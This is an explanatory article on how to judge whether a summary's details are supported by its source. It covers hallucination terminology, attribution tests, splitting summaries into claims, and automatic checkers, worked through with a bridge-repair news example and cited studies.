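# Grounded and ungrounded summaries: how to tell whether a summary's details come from its source

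## What is a grounded summary, and how does it differ from a free-form one?

A summary is a short text that stands in for a longer source, which may be one document or a set of them. Extractive summarisers copy sentences from the source, while abstractive ones write new sentences. The language models behind chatbots, which are trained to predict the next word of a text, normally write abstractive summaries. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* that this training favours plausible text and does not directly optimise for accuracy. A detail the model made up can read exactly like one it took from the source, and someone who has only the summary cannot tell them apart.

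A "grounded" summary usually means one whose details are based on its source. In grounded generation, the model receives the source and must rely on it, often citing the passages it used. In free-form generation, the model doesn't have to stay within a source or cite one, so it can draw on anything it learned in training. People also call a text "grounded" when a check shows that the source supports it. This is a different sense of the word, because a model can be given the source and still get it wrong.

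### A bridge and five claims

Suppose a local news item consists of five sentences:

- (S1) The council approved a bridge repair on 4 March.
- (S2) The repair costs £2.4 million.
- (S3) Engineers found rust in two of the bridge's six piers.
- (S4) The bridge closes for eight weeks from June.
- (S5) A trader objected.

A model summarizes them as follows: "The council approved a bridge repair in March, at a cost of £2.4 million. Engineers found rust in all six piers of the bridge, built in 1932. It will close for eight weeks."

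A claim is a statement in a summary that someone can check on its own. This example has five, though real summaries are rarely so easy to divide into separate claims.

| Claim | Relevant sentence of the source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The council approved the repair in March | S1 | Supported |
| The repair costs £2.4 million | S2 | Supported |
| Engineers found rust in all six piers | S3 | Contradicted |
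| The bridge dates from 1932 | None | Absent |
| The bridge will close for eight weeks | S4 | Supported |

A claim is supported if a careful reader would accept that it follows from the source, without outside knowledge. Support is based on entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, as "on 4 March" entails "in March". The rust and the 1932 date are unsupported details, which most of the literature calls hallucinations. Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports a summary's claims. *Trust but Verify* (Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer, 2025), a survey of more than 40 studies, similarly describes unfaithful content as content that the source does not verifiably support.

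The summary omits the trader. This doesn't make it less faithful, because an omission adds no claim, but it does lower coverage, the share of the source's important content that the summary includes. A summariser can therefore score well on faithfulness by being vague, even if its coverage is low. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the main reasons for a fall in a company's revenue and is told only that the company "faced challenges". The source supports this answer, but it is useless to the user, so Jacovi and colleagues disqualify such responses before scoring the rest.

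### Contradicted and absent details

Of the two bad claims about the bridge, a reader with the source can refute the one about rust in all six piers, but can't tell from the source whether the 1932 date is right.

The usual names for this difference come from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which draws the line slightly differently, sorting errors by where their material came from. An intrinsic hallucination combines terms from the source in a way that misrepresents it, while an extrinsic one adds material that the source lacks. One test article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, with Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival. One system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which was an intrinsic error because all of those words were in the article. The name "Nigel Goldsmith"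 in another summary was an extrinsic error because "Nigel" was not in the article. Nothing in the article confirmed or ruled out that Khan had been mayor, so an intrinsic error need not contradict the source.

In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) define the two terms differently from Maynez and colleagues. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one is a statement that the source can neither confirm nor refute. The difference affects how to classify the claim "A trader objected to the cost of the repair". The trader, the objection and the cost all appear in the source, so Maynez and colleagues would presumably call the error intrinsic. Ji and colleagues would call it extrinsic, because S5 gives no reason for the objection.

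The later version is still in use, for example in the 2025 survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*. But *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a third, in which "intrinsic" covers everything inconsistent with the input, including both contradicted and absent details, and "extrinsic" refers to inconsistency with the model's training data. Both errors about the bridge would then be intrinsic. Because the terms are used in three ways, "contradicted" and "absent" are safer words, and rates of "extrinsic" errors from different papers may not measure the same thing.

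Details absent from the source are a more common error than details that contradict it. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators mark up one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles by four older systems, and counted only words on which all three agreed. Between 16.9% and 19.9% of each system's summaries contained an intrinsic error, and between 63.3% and 71.5% contained an extrinsic one (a detail absent from the source). In a newer collection of 2,044 summary sentences, mostly from large language models, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, classed about 15% as unfaithful. They classed 12% of all sentences as fabricated, which leaves around 3% that contradicted the source. For GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, the unfaithful share was about 6%. The overall rate has dropped a long way, even allowing for the switch from whole summaries to sentences, but fabrication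 is still more common than contradiction.

### Faithful is not the same as true

Factuality is whether a claim is true of the world, whatever the source contains. If a local history book confirms that the bridge dates from 1932, the claim is true but still unsupported by the source. If the reporter misheard the council and the repair really costs £4.2 million, the summary's figure of "£2.4 million" is false even though it is faithful to the source.

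Bang and colleagues give a clearer example. A user gives a model a document that says the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, then asks where the games took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" is true but unfaithful to the document. Terminology also varies here. Jacovi and colleagues use "factuality" for both properties, and distinguish factuality with respect to a given context from factuality with respect to the world.

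Researchers disagree about whether a summary should include true information that is missing from its source. Maynez and colleagues favoured allowing such additions, arguing that people draw on background knowledge when they summarise and that a good sports report shows an understanding of the game. Ji and colleagues grant that additions can make a text more informative but note that most authors treat them with caution because readers cannot verify them. Jacovi and colleagues rule them out, and in their benchmark's prompts they instruct the model to use only the supplied document.

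The early evidence favoured the strict view. For the best system that Maynez and colleagues tested, 26.9% of summaries were faithful, and accepting true additions raised the acceptable share only to 34.7%. Most of what the system added was wrong. Newer models contain far more factual knowledge, so this argument is probably weaker now, but additions still have to be verified. A reader who wants to rely on the 1932 date has to find the history book, and nothing in the summary marks the date as the one detail that needs checking.

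### Two senses of "grounded"

Google Cloud's documentation uses "grounding" in two senses. In *Grounding API*, it means connecting a model's output to sources of information, which "reduces the chances of inventing content" but does not eliminate them. In *Check grounding with RAG*, it is a property of a finished text, whether a person or a model wrote it. That page documents a checker, a program that judges whether a passage supports a claim. A text is perfectly grounded if the supplied reference texts wholly entail every claim in it. A partly correct claim counts as ungrounded, such as the claim that Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in 1975, which has the right founders but the wrong year.

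Academic definitions of groundedness can combine a way of writing and a result. For example, *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness* (Abbes, Prato and colleagues, 2025) defines groundedness as generating responses that the context strictly supports. It is better to use "grounded generation" for the way of writing and "supported" for the result, since either can occur without the other.

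An experiment by Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, shows all four combinations. They trained versions of the language model T5 to answer questions in a conversation. They gave one version a passage containing the answer and another only the conversation. For a sample of 200 questions, annotators then compared the answers with the passage.

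| | Passage supports the answer | Passage does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| Model saw the passage | 87.9% | 12.1% |
| Model did not see the passage | 25.2% | 74.8% |

The percentages count only the answers that annotators could understand, which were 99% of answers with the passage and 57.8% without it. They are for the smaller of two model sizes, and the larger did about the same. The exact figures matter little here, because the models are old and were answering questions rather than summarizing. But the same four cases can arise in the bridge example. The model that had the article wrote both the correct cost and the false detail about rust. A model writing from memory might get the March approval right, if news of it was in the training data, and get the number of piers wrong.

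People who agree that "grounded" describes the result can still score the same summary differently. Three of the five claims about the bridge are supported, or 60%. Google Cloud's checker roughly estimates the share of supported claims, but it treats each sentence as one claim, and two of the bridge summary's three sentences are fully supported. Jacovi and colleagues mark a whole response as inaccurate if any claim in it is ungrounded, so the summary fails under their method. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) still uses the prompts from their benchmark, with updated language models as judges.

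### "According to P, s"

Rashkin and colleagues defined Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) so that annotators could judge support in the same way for summaries, conversations and descriptions of tables. A sentence *s* is attributable to a passage or set of passages *P* if a "generic hearer" would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the statement "According to *P*, *s*". For example, "According to the article, the repair costs £2.4 million" passes, but "According to the article, the bridge dates from 1932" fails even if the date is correct, because the article doesn't give it. Under the guidelines, annotators disregard whether the source is correct or trustworthy, so factuality doesn't affect the judgement.

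The full definition has four conditions:

1. The system supplies *P* along with *s*.
2. A reader can interpret *s* in its context.
3. The meaning of *s* in that context is a standalone proposition, a declarative sentence that a reader can understand once the time of speaking is fixed.
4. That proposition passes the "According to *P*" test.

The first condition, that the system must supply *P*, makes the system show its evidence. If the 1932 date is right, some document somewhere probably supports it, so a definition that let the annotator look for one would pass nearly any true statement. In summarisation, *P* is the source, so the condition is met automatically. A system can also supply a citation, which is a narrower pointer from one part of the summary to a particular passage. The record of which passages each statement is linked to is the summary's provenance. For a very long source,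 a system may summarise the parts and then summarise the summaries until one remains, a procedure known as staged summarisation or hierarchical merging. The final summary must still be tested against the original document, not an intermediate summary.

The test includes conditions about context because many sentences are neither true nor false by themselves. "It will close for eight weeks" could be about a bridge, a school or a shop. Before applying the test, a reader has to replace the sentence with what it means in context, such as "The bridge will close for eight weeks." Rashkin and colleagues call this paraphrase an explicature, a term from linguistics. It has the same truth conditions as the original sentence but makes sense without the earlier text. The meaning can also depend on the date. If the council approved a repair in March, "The council approved the repair last month" is true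 in April but no longer true in June.

In their annotation procedure, annotators first see only the summary and decide whether they understand everything in it. If they do, they then see the source and judge whether it supports the summary. Hiding the source at first turned out to be crucial, because people who can see it will use it to fill in a vague sentence without noticing. The second step is also strict. In one example from the guidelines for conversations, a passage says the New York subway opened in 1904, and a response that says "late 1904" fails because the passage doesn't support "late".

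### Three film lengths

Some cases are hard to judge however the test is worded. Rashkin and colleagues describe a passage that gives running times of 178 minutes for the theatrical edition of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, 179 for *The Two Towers* and 201 for *The Return of the King*. The candidate sentence says the full running time of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy is 558 minutes. That is the sum of the three times, but the passage doesn't state it, so it is unclear whether the sentence is attributable to the passage.

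The sum is correct, and the definition allows the arithmetic because it allows reasoning over several parts of a source. ("Engineers found rust in a third of the piers" would be fine for the bridge.) But the reader must also know that these three films make up the trilogy, and must assume that all three figures are for theatrical editions, when the passage specifies this only for the first. Some hearers would affirm the sentence immediately, and others would hesitate to.

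Ding and colleagues take this as a flaw in the idea of a generic hearer. Real annotators differ in what they know. Their own example is an article in which the golfer Jack Nicklaus collects six green jackets, and a summary in which he wins the Masters Tournament six times. To a golf fan these are the same statement. Their remedy is a separate class for such sentences. Write *D* for the source, *E* for outside knowledge and ⊨ for "entails":

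- Supported: *D* ⊨ *s*
- Contradicting: *D* ⊨ ¬*s*
- Out-Dependent: *D* ⊭ *s*, but *D* and *E* together ⊨ *s*
- Fabricated: *D* entails neither *s* nor ¬*s*, and *D* and *E* together do not entail *s*

*E* excludes knowledge of the language itself, including how people ordinarily use it. This matters in the bridge example because a normal reader takes "two of six" as the full count, so "all six" contradicts S3, even though finding rust in two piers does not strictly rule out rust in the other four.

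About 9% of the sentences in their collection were Out-Dependent, too many to ignore. The film total seems to belong in this class, and so does the 1932 date if a history book confirms it. But the reader can connect the film total to the source with a small piece of common knowledge, whereas nothing in the source leads to the date the model added. The class is useful for showing where annotators will disagree, but it doesn't determine what a summary may contain. If "supported" means supported without outside knowledge, neither claim qualifies, though few people would complain about the film total.

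### When the human summaries failed

Rashkin and colleagues tested their definition on news summaries, among other things. They took 200 articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* and compared summaries from three systems, dating from 2017 to 2020, with the dataset's human-written reference summaries. Five annotators judged each summary as a whole, and the majority decided the result.

| Summary by | Annotators could interpret it | Attributable, out of those |
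|---|---|---|
| MatchSum (extractive) | 90.0% | 99.4% |
| Pointer-Generator (hybrid: copies and rewrites) | 90.0% | 97.8% |
| BigBird (abstractive) | 90.0% | 87.2% |
| Journalists (references) | 86.0% | 54.1% |

In counts, the extractive system had one failure among 180 interpretable summaries, the hybrid had four, the abstractive system had 23, and the journalists had 79 among 172. The order of the machines is unsurprising, since copied sentences leave little room for invention. But two sentences copied from different places can still put events in the wrong order or attach a pronoun to the wrong person, which is why the researchers judged each summary as a whole.

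The interpretability ratings in the first column are unreliable. On a sample of 50 summaries, the annotators agreed with two of the authors about interpretability no better than chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement on attribution was higher, at 0.61. Still, the interpretability filter cannot explain the journalists' lower score. Even if every uninterpretable reference counted as attributable and every uninterpretable BigBird summary counted as a failure, the references would reach about 60% and BigBird would have 78%.

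The human-written references scored badly because they were originally the bulleted highlights that ran alongside each article. The journalists wrote them for readers who could also see the headline and pictures and might already follow the subject. One highlight places the football club Blackpool at the bottom of its division, but the article doesn't give the club's position. The writer probably assumed that readers of the sports pages knew it. One unsupported phrase like this makes the whole summary count as unsupported, so the score of 54.1% is not an error rate for journalists and is compatible with highlights that are mostly supported and almost entirely true.

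Maynez and colleagues had found the same problem with BBC articles, where 76.9% of the reference summaries contained something that the article did not support. Those references were the articles' introductory sentences, removed and relabelled as summaries, so a fact that appeared only in the introduction had no support in the remaining text.

Rashkin and colleagues suspect the common cause is that nobody had told the writers to stay within the document. Their other datasets fit that explanation. In one, paid crowd workers could use or ignore a Wikipedia passage as they chatted, and they often added their own thoughts and opinions. Only 15.6% of their replies were attributable, compared with 91.0% of human-written descriptions of tables. The highlights were free-form writing by well-informed people, yet summarisers learned from them as model answers for years. Ji and colleagues warn that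 training on such pairs of source and summary can encourage a model to write details that its source does not contain.

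## How is a summary broken into details that can be checked?

A single verdict on a whole summary, like the one Rashkin and colleagues used, doesn't show which detail is wrong. The usual way around this is to split the summary into claims and check them one at a time. For the bridge summary, the procedure has five steps:

1. Split each sentence into claims. "Engineers found rust in all six piers of the bridge, built in 1932" becomes one claim about the rust and another about the date.
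2. Rewrite each claim so that it stands alone, for example by replacing "it" with "the bridge". Researchers call this decontextualisation.
3. Find the passages of the source that bear on each claim. S3 bears on the rust, and nothing bears on the date.
4. Decide whether those passages support the claim. A person or a program can do this.
5. Combine the verdicts into a score, or into a list of unsupported details.

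### The share of supported claims

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) popularized breaking text into details that can be checked, which it used to measure the accuracy of biographies written by chatbots. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The paper therefore checked "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. Researchers had already used similar units to score the content of summaries.

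If *A* is the set of claims in a summary *y*, and *C* is the source, the score is

*f*(*y*) = (1/|*A*|) × Σ 1[*C* supports *a*]

where the sum runs over every claim *a* in *A*, and the bracket is worth 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if not. For the bridge summary this gives (1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/5 = 0.6. Omissions don't affect it. A model's FActScore is the average of *f* over all its responses, leaving out refusals.

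Min and colleagues used Wikipedia as *C*, so their scores are closer to factuality than to faithfulness. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted a list of the claims in each biography. One group of annotators corrected the list, and another labelled each claim. The scores were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. These systems date from 2023, so the numbers are only of historical interest.

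Annotators could also label a claim "irrelevant", and the published percentages add up only if irrelevant claims stay in the denominator. Leaving them out of *A* would raise PerplexityAI's score to about 85%.

The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions roughly hold for biographies checked against Wikipedia, but often fail for summaries. A wrong cost for the bridge repair is worse than a wrong construction date, and a set of news articles may well give different costs and dates.

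The score also depends on how finely the summary is split. Suppose a splitter turns "The council approved the bridge repair in March" into three claims: the council approved a repair, the repair is to a bridge, and the approval came in March. The bridge summary now has five supported claims out of seven, so its score rises from 60% to 71% even though its text hasn't changed. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) reports that *FActScore* results do vary with the splitting method in this way. Comparing scores from two papers that split differently therefore makes little sense.

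### Sentences that resist checking

Some sentences contain nothing to check, and others have more than one meaning. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, a method that handles both problems before splitting a sentence into details. Claimify was designed for chatbot answers, but its developers have since applied it to book summaries. A language model processes each sentence in three stages, using the neighbouring sentences as context.

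In the selection stage, the model drops sentences without verifiable content and removes unverifiable parts from the rest. For example, it should remove "iconic" from "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes".

The disambiguation stage looks for unclear references, as in "They will update the policy next year", and for unclear grammar. In one example, John stresses how much executives have supported him, "highlighting the importance of mentorship." This could mean that John talked about mentorship or that the writer added the point as a comment. The model decides whether a group of readers, given the context, would probably agree on one meaning. If so, it rewrites the sentence to make that meaning explicit. If not, it labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it, even if parts of it are clear.

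In the last step, decomposition, the model writes out the claims and puts inferred context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]." The brackets are useful because a wrong inference inside them comes from the model that split the summary, not from the summary.

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other splitters on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. The original text entailed 99% of Claimify's claims. VeriScore did equally well on this measure, but its claims covered only 56% of the verifiable details, compared with 88% for Claimify. A splitter can avoid mistakes by skipping difficult details, just as a summariser can avoid them by being vague.

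When Claimify sets aside an ambiguous sentence, that sentence never enters *A*, so it can't lower the summary's score. Anyone reporting the score should also report how many sentences the splitter dropped.

### What splitting gets wrong

Language models split ordinary sentences into claims fairly reliably. In *WiCE*, Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 split 700 Wikipedia sentences and asked crowd workers to check the results. The claims covered all of the original's information for 92.3% of sentences, and 97.7% of the individual claims were correct. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), people and ChatGPT split 211 of 277 sentences into the same number of claims. When the numbers differed, ChatGPT usually produced more claims.

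The remaining mistakes can make a score too high or too low. A claim that is too coarse may pass when the source supports only part of it, an error that recurs in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026). If the sentence about rust and 1932 isn't split, a checker may find the rust in the source and overlook the date.

A sentence can be split into smaller and smaller claims, with no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson split "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" all the way down to "California exists". Claims like this inflate the score. Fine splitting can also change the meaning. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) gives the example of the Arctic Ocean, which is surrounded by North America, Europe and Asia together. A splitter that makes a separate claim for each continent produces "The Arctic Ocean is surrounded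 by the land masses of Europe", which is false.

Rewriting a claim to stand alone can replace a pronoun with the wrong noun. Suppose a summary says "The mayor thanked the engineer after she inspected the piers", and in the source the engineer inspected them. If the splitter writes "The mayor inspected the piers", the checker will report an error that the summary doesn't contain.

A splitter can even correct the text it is splitting. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a sentence credited Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal with founding the World Bank. The splitter wrote that they did not found the bank, so the checker would never have received the false claim. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* recommends discarding any claim that the original sentence doesn't support, which would catch both the Marcos error and the misplaced pronoun.

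That filter doesn't help when the splitter drops the connection between two claims. For example, "The bridge will close for eight weeks because engineers found rust in two of its piers" scores 100% when split in two, since S4 supports the closure and S3 supports the rust. But the source never gives the rust as the reason for the closure. Splitting "Engineers found the rust after the council approved the repair" similarly loses the order of events. In a real case from Hu and colleagues, a sentence said that France cancelled 183 Pakistanis' visas and deported 118 people because of Imran Khan's criticism of President Macron. The splitter kept the cancellations and the deportations but lost the reason. Hu and colleagues fix this by repeating the reason in both claims. Another option is to make the connection a separate claim.

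### How much context to add

A claim needs enough context to identify what it is about, but everything added is one more thing to verify. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) uses the claim "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986", from a text about Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" isn't enough, because a document about someone else with that name might seem to confirm the claim. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" solves this. Adding her date of birth and the club she played for goes too far, because the claim may then fail just because a document about her doesn't mention those details.

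A claim is called "molecular" if it meets two criteria. It must mean the same thing alone as it did in context, and of all the rewrites that achieve this, it should be the one that the most documents would fully support.

Gunjal and Durrett tested how often adding context to a claim means its source no longer supports it. They rewrote claims from ChatGPT answers to include more context, then generated articles that supported the original claim but lacked one of the added details. For example, "The album was released in 2018" was rewritten to specify the compilation album "Blackpink in Your Area", so an article that didn't call it a compilation no longer supported the claim. This problem affected 1.7% of claims with a cautious rewriting prompt and 9.6% with a simple one.

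Adding too little context did more harm in their other test, which used biographies of people who share a name. Without rewriting, a checker reached the right verdict from the right person's page for 68.7% of claims. The molecular method raised this to 74.7% and the simple prompt to 76.2%. However, molecular claims carried needless detail less often, at 24% against 56% with the simple prompt, in a sample of only 25 claims.

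This matters more for a summary of a large set of documents than for a summary of one article, where there is usually only one bridge and one council.

### Verdicts, and claims that rest on several passages

The formula uses only two verdicts, supported or not. Someone correcting the summary also needs to know whether the source contradicts an unsupported detail or doesn't mention it. They can replace a contradicted detail with the right one, but they have to delete an absent one or look for it elsewhere. Contradiction is also easier to show than absence, because one sentence of the source can refute a detail, while showing that it is absent requires checking the whole source.

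Label sets differ in how they treat harder cases. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), a method for tracing errors in summaries, has a label for sources that are ambiguous or contradict themselves.

| Case | *FActScore* | *WiCE* | *VeriTrail* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source supports the whole claim | Supported | Supported | Fully supported |
| The source supports only part of it | No separate label | Partially supported | Not fully supported |
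| The source contradicts it | Not supported | Not supported | Not fully supported |
| The source doesn't mention it | Not supported | Not supported | Not fully supported |
| The source is ambiguous or conflicts with itself | No separate label | No separate label | Inconclusive |

If one article put the cost of the bridge repair at £2.4 million and another put it at £4.2 million, "inconclusive" would be the natural verdict on either figure. In the *VeriTrail* experiments, at least one method gave this verdict for 4% of claims from book summaries and 8% from answers about news stories.

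Splitting sentences into claims makes partial support less common but doesn't eliminate it. In *WiCE*, 55% of whole sentences were partially supported, compared with 18% of the claims split from them. These rates are higher than in ordinary text because Kamoi and colleagues filtered out the easy cases.

Several passages can also together fully support a claim that no single passage fully supports. *VeriTrail* gives the example of a claim that Company X bought two startups in 2020 as part of a move into healthcare. One passage mentions one acquisition, another mentions the other, and a third describes the company's strategy for that year.

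Some scoring methods cannot handle this. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, compare each claim with each piece of the source separately and keep the highest score:

score(*a*) = max Entail(*a*, *d*), over all pieces *d* of the source

The claim about Company X would probably score low because no single piece entails it. *VeriTrail* collects relevant sentences wherever they appear and gives one verdict on all of them together. The difference matters in practice because the supported and partially supported claims in *WiCE* rested on an average of 1.9 source sentences, and the unsplit sentences on 3.1.

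### When splitting helps a checker

Splitting a summary shows which detail is wrong, but it doesn't always make the verdicts more accurate. Hu and colleagues tested three splitting methods with three checkers (AlignScore, MiniCheck and the language model GPT-4o-mini). For each text, the system searched Wikipedia or Google for evidence on every claim, scored the claims, and combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which a few low scores pull down sharply. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on supported texts and accuracy on unsupported texts, so random guessing scores about 50%.

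| Text | Checker | Without splitting | With splitting (range of three methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences from *WiCE* | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2–56.9% |
| Single sentences from *WiCE* | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 71.1–76.8% |
| ChatGPT answers | AlignScore | 50.9% | 51.0–56.1% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 56.3–59.0% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 57.9–67.3% |

Splitting tended to help when the checker was struggling and to hurt when it was already doing well. Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Let *A*(*k*) now stand for a checker's accuracy on text of complexity *k*. Splitting lowers the complexity from *k*ₒ to *k*_d, but adds splitting errors *E*_d and increases the retrieval error from *e*ᵣ to *E*ᵣ, because there are more searches to go wrong. It pays off if

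*A*(*k*_d) × (1 − *E*_d) × (1 − *E*ᵣ) > *A*(*k*ₒ) × (1 − *e*ᵣ)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose splitting raises the total error from 5% to 15%. If a weak checker's accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, its overall accuracy still improves, from 57% to about 64%. If a strong checker's accuracy rises from 90% to 94%, its overall accuracy falls from about 86% to 80%.

One experiment tested the effect of complexity by joining between one and nine single-sentence claims and splitting the result into a fixed number of parts. For one sentence, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell steadily from 0.94 unsplit to 0.85 with nine parts. For five sentences, it rose from 0.75 unsplit to 0.86 with three parts, then fell to 0.79 with nine. The best number of parts was never more than the number of sentences, so the best splits were far coarser than atomic facts.

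Much of the harm from splitting seems to come from bad splits. When GPT-4o reviewed and repaired the splits from the *FActScore* method, balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly higher than without splitting.

Checking a summary against a short source should involve less retrieval error, since the evidence is already there. Even so, *MiniCheck* (2024) found no consistent benefit from splitting in tests against supplied documents, and splitting took two to four times as much computation. Kamoi and colleagues did find gains with older and weaker models, including on news summaries. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers a possible explanation. In its tests, splitting improved results only if each claim came with evidence matched to it, and repeating the same evidence for every claim could make results worse.

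The main reason to split a summary is therefore to locate errors. As a compromise, *VeriTrail* breaks a claim into smaller parts to guide the search for evidence but judges the claim as a whole, so the check still covers a causal link between the parts.

### How far people agree

People disagree even about which sentences contain something to check. Three annotators familiar with language technology sorted the Copilot sentences for Metropolitansky and Larson. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.44 in the first practice round and 0.72 after two practice rounds, in which they discussed their disagreements.

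The five crowd workers who judged each *WiCE* claim agreed on their verdicts with an alpha of 0.62, almost the same as the 0.61 for attribution in Rashkin and colleagues' study. The *WiCE* workers had passed a qualification test, but the claims were hard, and about half required some inference. Min and colleagues report that pairs of freelancers gave the same label to between 88% and 96% of claims, depending on the system. These percentages include matches that occur by chance, which alpha corrects for. A rough correction, based on how often each label occurred, gives values between 0.73 and 0.93. These are still higher than the alpha for *WiCE*, probably because Min and colleagues used biographies, which consist mostly of names, dates and jobs.

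Annotators can also make mistakes when they look in the wrong place. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 claims from PerplexityAI that annotators had marked as unsupported, and found that three verdicts were wrong. One of the three claims was that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. Arbore's Wikipedia page didn't include this, but the newspaper's page did.

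## How well do automatic checkers find unsupported details?

Checking by hand is slow. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) spent about four minutes on each difficult claim they re-examined. Automatic checkers do the same job in bulk. The main kinds count shared words, compare answers drawn from the summary and the source, test whether the source entails the summary, or ask a language model whether the source supports it. Lamsiyah and colleagues also list graph-based methods.

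### Counting shared words

ROUGE (2004) measures how many words, or sequences of words, a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. This is a poor test of support. For example, suppose the reference is S3 from the bridge article, "Engineers found rust in two of the bridge's six piers," which has ten words (counting "bridge's" as "bridge") and nine pairs of adjacent words.

| Summary sentence | Correct? | Words of S3 recovered | Word pairs recovered |
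|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers found rust in two piers of the bridge | Yes | 9 of 10 | 6 of 9 |
| Engineers found rust in all six piers of the bridge | No | 9 of 10 | 6 of 9 |
| Corrosion affects a third of the supports | Yes | 2 of 10 | 1 of 9 |

The first sentence lacks "six" and the second lacks "two", and ROUGE penalizes both equally. The third sentence is a fair paraphrase, but it scores far lower than the false one. "Rust in all six piers" scores well on overlap because the model took nearly every word of it from the source.

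Low overlap does not reliably indicate invention either. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) tried to collect answers rich in errors by keeping only questions on which a large model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1 against the correct answer. They then added two other models' answers to the same questions. Only 35% of the answers in the finished set were unfaithful.

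### Comparing answers to questions

QAGS (2020) generates questions from the summary, answers each one separately from the summary and from the source, and compares the answers. For "How many piers have rust?" the bridge summary gives "all six" and the article gives "two". For "When did the bridge open?" the summary suggests 1932 and the article has no answer. These mismatches reveal both errors. QuestEval (2021) also generates questions from the source and tests whether the summary can answer them, so its score reflects coverage as well as support.

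These methods find an error only if one of the questions is about it. "What did engineers find in the piers?" has the answer "rust" in both the source and the summary, so the false number goes undetected. QAGS also compares answers by the words they share, so "all six" and "two of the six" count as a partial match. One program writes the questions, another answers them and a third step compares the answers, so a mistake at any stage can look like a mistake in the summary.

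### Testing for entailment, one passage at a time

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates how likely it is that the first entails the second. Early models learned mostly from pairs of single sentences and coped badly with whole articles. SummaC (2022) works around this by scoring every sentence of the source against every sentence of the summary. In its simplest version, it keeps the best score for each summary sentence and averages those. With invented scores, the bridge example might look like this:

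| Text to check | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The repair costs £2.4 million | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Engineers found rust in all six piers | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| The bridge dates from 1932 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| The council approved a bridge repair in March, at a cost of £2.4 million | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

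Taking the best score makes sense when one passage is enough, since the four sentences unrelated to the cost shouldn't lower the claim's score. But the summary's own first sentence, in the last row, is correct and still fails at a threshold of 0.5. S1 doesn't give the cost and S2 doesn't mention the council, so neither entails the whole sentence. Splitting the sentence into claims fixes this case, but it doesn't help when a single claim rests on several passages, like the one about Company X.

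The best score can also be too high. If each irrelevant passage has a 1% chance of getting a high score by accident, and these accidents are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 such passages scores high is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The method also does not detect disagreement between sources. If one article puts the cost of the repair at £2.4 million and another at £4.2 million, either figure passes.

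AlignScore (2023) trains on several kinds of text comparison and checks summaries against larger chunks of the source. The whole bridge article would fit into one chunk, so the summary's first sentence should pass. The same problem recurs when the two facts are far enough apart to fall in different chunks.

Entailment models are old but still useful. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) tested checkers on answers altered to contain errors. A good checker's score should fall as the alterations get worse, so the ideal rank correlation between the two is −1. In one pipeline, the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, split the text into pieces and an entailment model judged them. This pipeline's correlation was −0.96, compared with −0.79 for the 4-billion-parameter version judging by itself. The difference in model size makes this comparison unfair, but judges built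 on small open models were generally weaker in these tests.

### Small models trained for the task

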